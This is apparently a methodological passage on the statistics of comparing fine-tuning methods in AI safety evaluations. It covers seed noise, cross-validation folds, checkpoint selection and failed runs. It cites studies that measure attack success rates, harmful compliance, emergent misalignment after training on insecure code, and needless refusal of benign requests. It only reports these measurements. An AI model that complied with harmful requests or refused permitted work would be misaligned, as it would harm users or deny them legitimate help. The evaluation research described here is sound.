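Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models on two harmless instruction data sets, five times for each combination, changing only the seed. In the most extreme of many cases, the share of 440 harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. Five results usually span about 2.3 standard deviations, so this range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. Random sampling of the responses could explain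 at most 2 points of that. The typical standard deviation is lower than in this extreme case.

Several smaller studies repeated some of their training runs. *DACE* (2026) and *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) used three seeds, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used two. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) trained and evaluated one configuration twice without fixing a seed.

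| Source | Score | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues | harmful requests fulfilled | range of 9 points in the most extreme case |
| *DACE* | attack success rate | standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.6 points for two methods |
| *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* | attack success rate | standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points |
| *Safety for Whom?* | unsafe responses | difference of up to 2.3 points |
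| *Safety for Whom?* | refusals of benign requests | difference of up to 8 points |
| *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* | harm score before an attack | difference of 8 points |

This variation matters more when the gap between the methods is small. The two methods in *DACE* differed by 12.8 points, about 13 times the standard error from three seeds per method, so seed noise cannot plausibly explain the difference. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, the two runs of one configuration differed from each other as much as several of the methods did. The 3-point difference in the running example is closer to the second case.

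A team cannot safely take these figures from a different task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured accuracy over five seeds on a range of language tasks and found standard deviations from about 0.3 to 4.3 points. A team also cannot assume that other scores are stable because scores on a knowledge test are. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that measures of cognitive bias varied more between seeds than MMLU scores did.

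In the running example, the fold differences vary about as much as chance in the items alone would predict, which suggests little seed noise. But ten folds are too few to rule out run-to-run noise with a standard deviation of 5 points in the difference. The fold-based interval includes any such noise, as long as each run had its own seed, but the item-based interval leaves out any effect of the seed on a model's true score.

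### Why extra seeds on one split are not enough

A common shortcut is to divide the items once, train several models with different seeds on the same 900 items, and average their scores on the same 100. Eve and colleagues show that averaging K runs divides only part of the error in the test score by K, the part that depends on which test items a particular run gets wrong. The rest comes from which items ended up in the test set, and it is common to every model trained on that split.

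Suppose the variance of a single fold difference is 16 squared points, of which 10 come from the split and 6 from the run. With ten seeds on one split, the variance of the average is 10 + 6/10, or 10.6, so the standard error is 3.3 points. Ten folds with one seed each also require twenty runs, but reduce the standard error to 1.26 points.

Eve and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 20 training runs. For a regression on randomly drawn features, 65% of the noise was specific to the run, which should favour repeated seeds. Using 20 runs on one split was still only as good as using a single run with a test set 2.3 times as large. With a new split for each run, the 20 runs were as good as a single run with a test set 9.3 times as large.

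A small spread between seeds is not a confidence interval. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points over three seeds, but warns readers not to use them to judge whether two models differ. Every seed is scored on the same items, so the standard deviations leave out the variation that comes from the choice of items, which the paper calls the dominant source of uncertainty.

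### Choosing settings and checkpoints on the test items

Fine-tuning produces many candidate models, one for each saved checkpoint under each setting. If the team picks A's best checkpoint by its score on the held-out fold, luck inflates A's result. Suppose A has five equally good checkpoints per fold, and any two of them differ in correctness on 6 of the 100 test items. The best of the five will then score about 2 points above their average. If the team simply uses B's final checkpoint, selecting A's best could account for two thirds of the 3-point lead. This inflation is roughly the same in every fold, so it too adds little to the spread between folds.

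Choosing one checkpoint for all folds based on its result on all 1,000 items would reduce the bonus to about 0.6 points. Giving B the same number of candidate checkpoints would cancel most of the bonus, but only if B's candidates vary as much as A's.

Such selection happens easily, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's test of whether stopping early prevents misalignment. They looked for the latest checkpoint at which insecure code had caused no significant loss on their alignment benchmark. In five of the seven affected runs, that checkpoint had kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This helps show when misalignment emerges, but because the checkpoints were chosen for looking safe on the benchmark's 240 prompts, estimating how safe they are requires other prompts. *Safety for Whom?* recommends choosing the stopping point from the measured balance between harmful compliance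 and needless refusal, and a checkpoint chosen that way also needs to be evaluated on other prompts.

To keep the selection within the training data, the team can set aside 100 of the 900 training items in each fold, choose the checkpoint on those, and use the held-out fold only once, for the final score. Eve and colleagues point out that any overconfidence this selection causes is then a property of the procedure that the comparison should measure. Choosing on 100 items is also noisy, and because the choice varies from fold to fold, the spread across folds reflects that noise.

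Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, propose choosing settings by accuracy on the task the developer is fine-tuning the model for. This avoids using safety items for selection and resembles what developers do in practice. It also affects the result, because in their experiments harmfulness generally rose in the first two rounds of training and then declined, while task accuracy was usually highest at the end. A comparison after one round would have made fine-tuning look more dangerous than it was for the models developers would probably release.

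### Failed runs

Some fine-tuning runs go badly wrong. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one model to reason in Greek with three seeds and got accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. In the weak run, the model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training method that they were trying to interpret. The three accuracies have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and by their formula, detecting a 3-point difference with that much variation would take about 45 seeds per method. One failure in three runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

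A few failed runs can change which model has the higher average. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 restaurant and business reviews at a time. XLM-RoBERTa usually did better, but a few of its runs failed badly enough to give BERT the higher average, by 0.6 points. With a single split, BERT came out ahead in only 24% of 50 repetitions, and a larger test set did not help. With an average over 20 splits, BERT came out ahead in 56%, because 20 runs were more likely than one to include failures.

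A t interval handles rare failures poorly. Suppose A leads by 3 points when its training succeeds, but one run in ten collapses and loses 30 points, so the difference in expected score is zero. About 35% of ten-fold studies would contain no failed run, and more than half of those would show a significant lead for A. The false positive rate from this cause alone would be close to 20%.

Whether failures should count depends on what the team would do with a failed model. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest judging methods by how often one beats the other, and propose 75% as the threshold for a meaningful advantage. In the running example, A won seven of ten folds, just below that threshold. XLM-RoBERTa beats BERT by this measure, although BERT has the better average. If a team can recognise a failed run before release and train again, the win rate better reflects the results it will get. If failures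 could reach users unnoticed, the average is the better guide, and for safety the worst runs should also be reported separately.

A failed run can also cause the judge to mislabel responses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions with one-letter or one-word answers, and some models then answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The researchers conclude that these labels reflected a lack of capability, not a lack of safety. Deleting such runs after seeing the safety scores would be another form of selection on the test items. The team should fix a rule in advance, such as a minimum accuracy on validation items from the training part, apply it to A and B alike, and retrain whenever a run fails it. The report should give the number of failures and the result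 with the failed runs included.

### Crossing seeds with folds

To learn how much of the variation comes from the seed, the team has to train more than once on the same fold. In one workable design, the team trains A and B with two seeds each in every one of the ten folds, for 40 runs in total. Within a pair, A and B use the same training items, test items and seed, and the same data order where the methods allow it. This pairing requires no extra runs and removes random effects that A and B share. Drawing new seeds for each fold is safest, because any lasting effect of a reused seed would be shared by all folds.

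Each fold now has two differences. Let W be the variance between the two differences in a fold, averaged over folds, and let B² be the variance of the ten fold averages. With s seeds per fold, the estimates are

run component: W

fold component: B² − W/s

The run component includes variation from the random sampling of responses. The team can measure this variation by sampling again from the same models, without further training. It is not always small. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that refusal decisions flipped at an average rate of 19.4% with ordinary random sampling, and 7.8% even with the randomness setting at zero.

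If W is 6 and B² is 13 squared points, the fold component is 10. The standard error is √(13/10), or 1.14 points, compared with 1.26 for one seed per fold, so doubling the number of runs narrows the interval by only a tenth. Adding more seeds could not bring the standard error below 1 point, because the fold component would remain. Treating the 20 differences as independent would give a standard error of about 0.88 points, which is too small.

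The second seed mainly helps the team estimate the run component. Ten folds with two seeds each determine its standard deviation to within a factor of about 1.8, far better than three seeds on one split. If the component is small, one seed per fold is enough in later studies, and the team can use further runs for new random folds, as Eve and colleagues recommend. The team cannot estimate the between-fold covariance or the effect of the base model from this design. To study the effect of the base model, the team could repeat a smaller version, say five folds with one seed, on two other base models, which would take 20 more runs.

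### When only one run per model is affordable

For large models, a team may not be able to do even ten runs. Suppose it fine-tunes A and B once each on separate data, tests both models on the 1,000 items and gets the results in the example. The item-based interval from 0.5 to 5.5 points is then valid for these two models, under the usual conditions on the items. The team should report the result as a comparison of two models, not two methods.

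The team can add how much seed noise its conclusion would survive. If each model's score varies between seeds with standard deviation u, the standard error for a comparison of the methods on this base model is about

√(1.26² + 2u²)

The interval excludes zero only if u is below about 0.6 points, and most of the standard deviations in the table above are larger. If u were 1.5 points, a middling value, the interval would run from about −1.8 to 7.8. The formula slightly overstates the uncertainty because both terms include some of the noise in individual responses, but the team still could not honestly claim that method A is better.

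Kaplan's null test doesn't measure training noise, because it uses a single finished model. A second run of just one of the two procedures would help more. It would give only a crude estimate of u, but if the two runs of that procedure differed by 8 points, a 3-point lead of one procedure over the other could not be interpreted.

Readers also need to know the exact base model, how the team chose the settings and checkpoint, which items it used to choose them, how many runs it started and discarded, and how it sampled the responses. If the model can reason before it answers, they need to know the reasoning setting too. Kaplan found that fine-tuning on harmful advice barely changed such a model's answers until reasoning was switched off. If the team publishes the result for each item, others can compute a paired interval and later combine it with runs from other seeds and base models.
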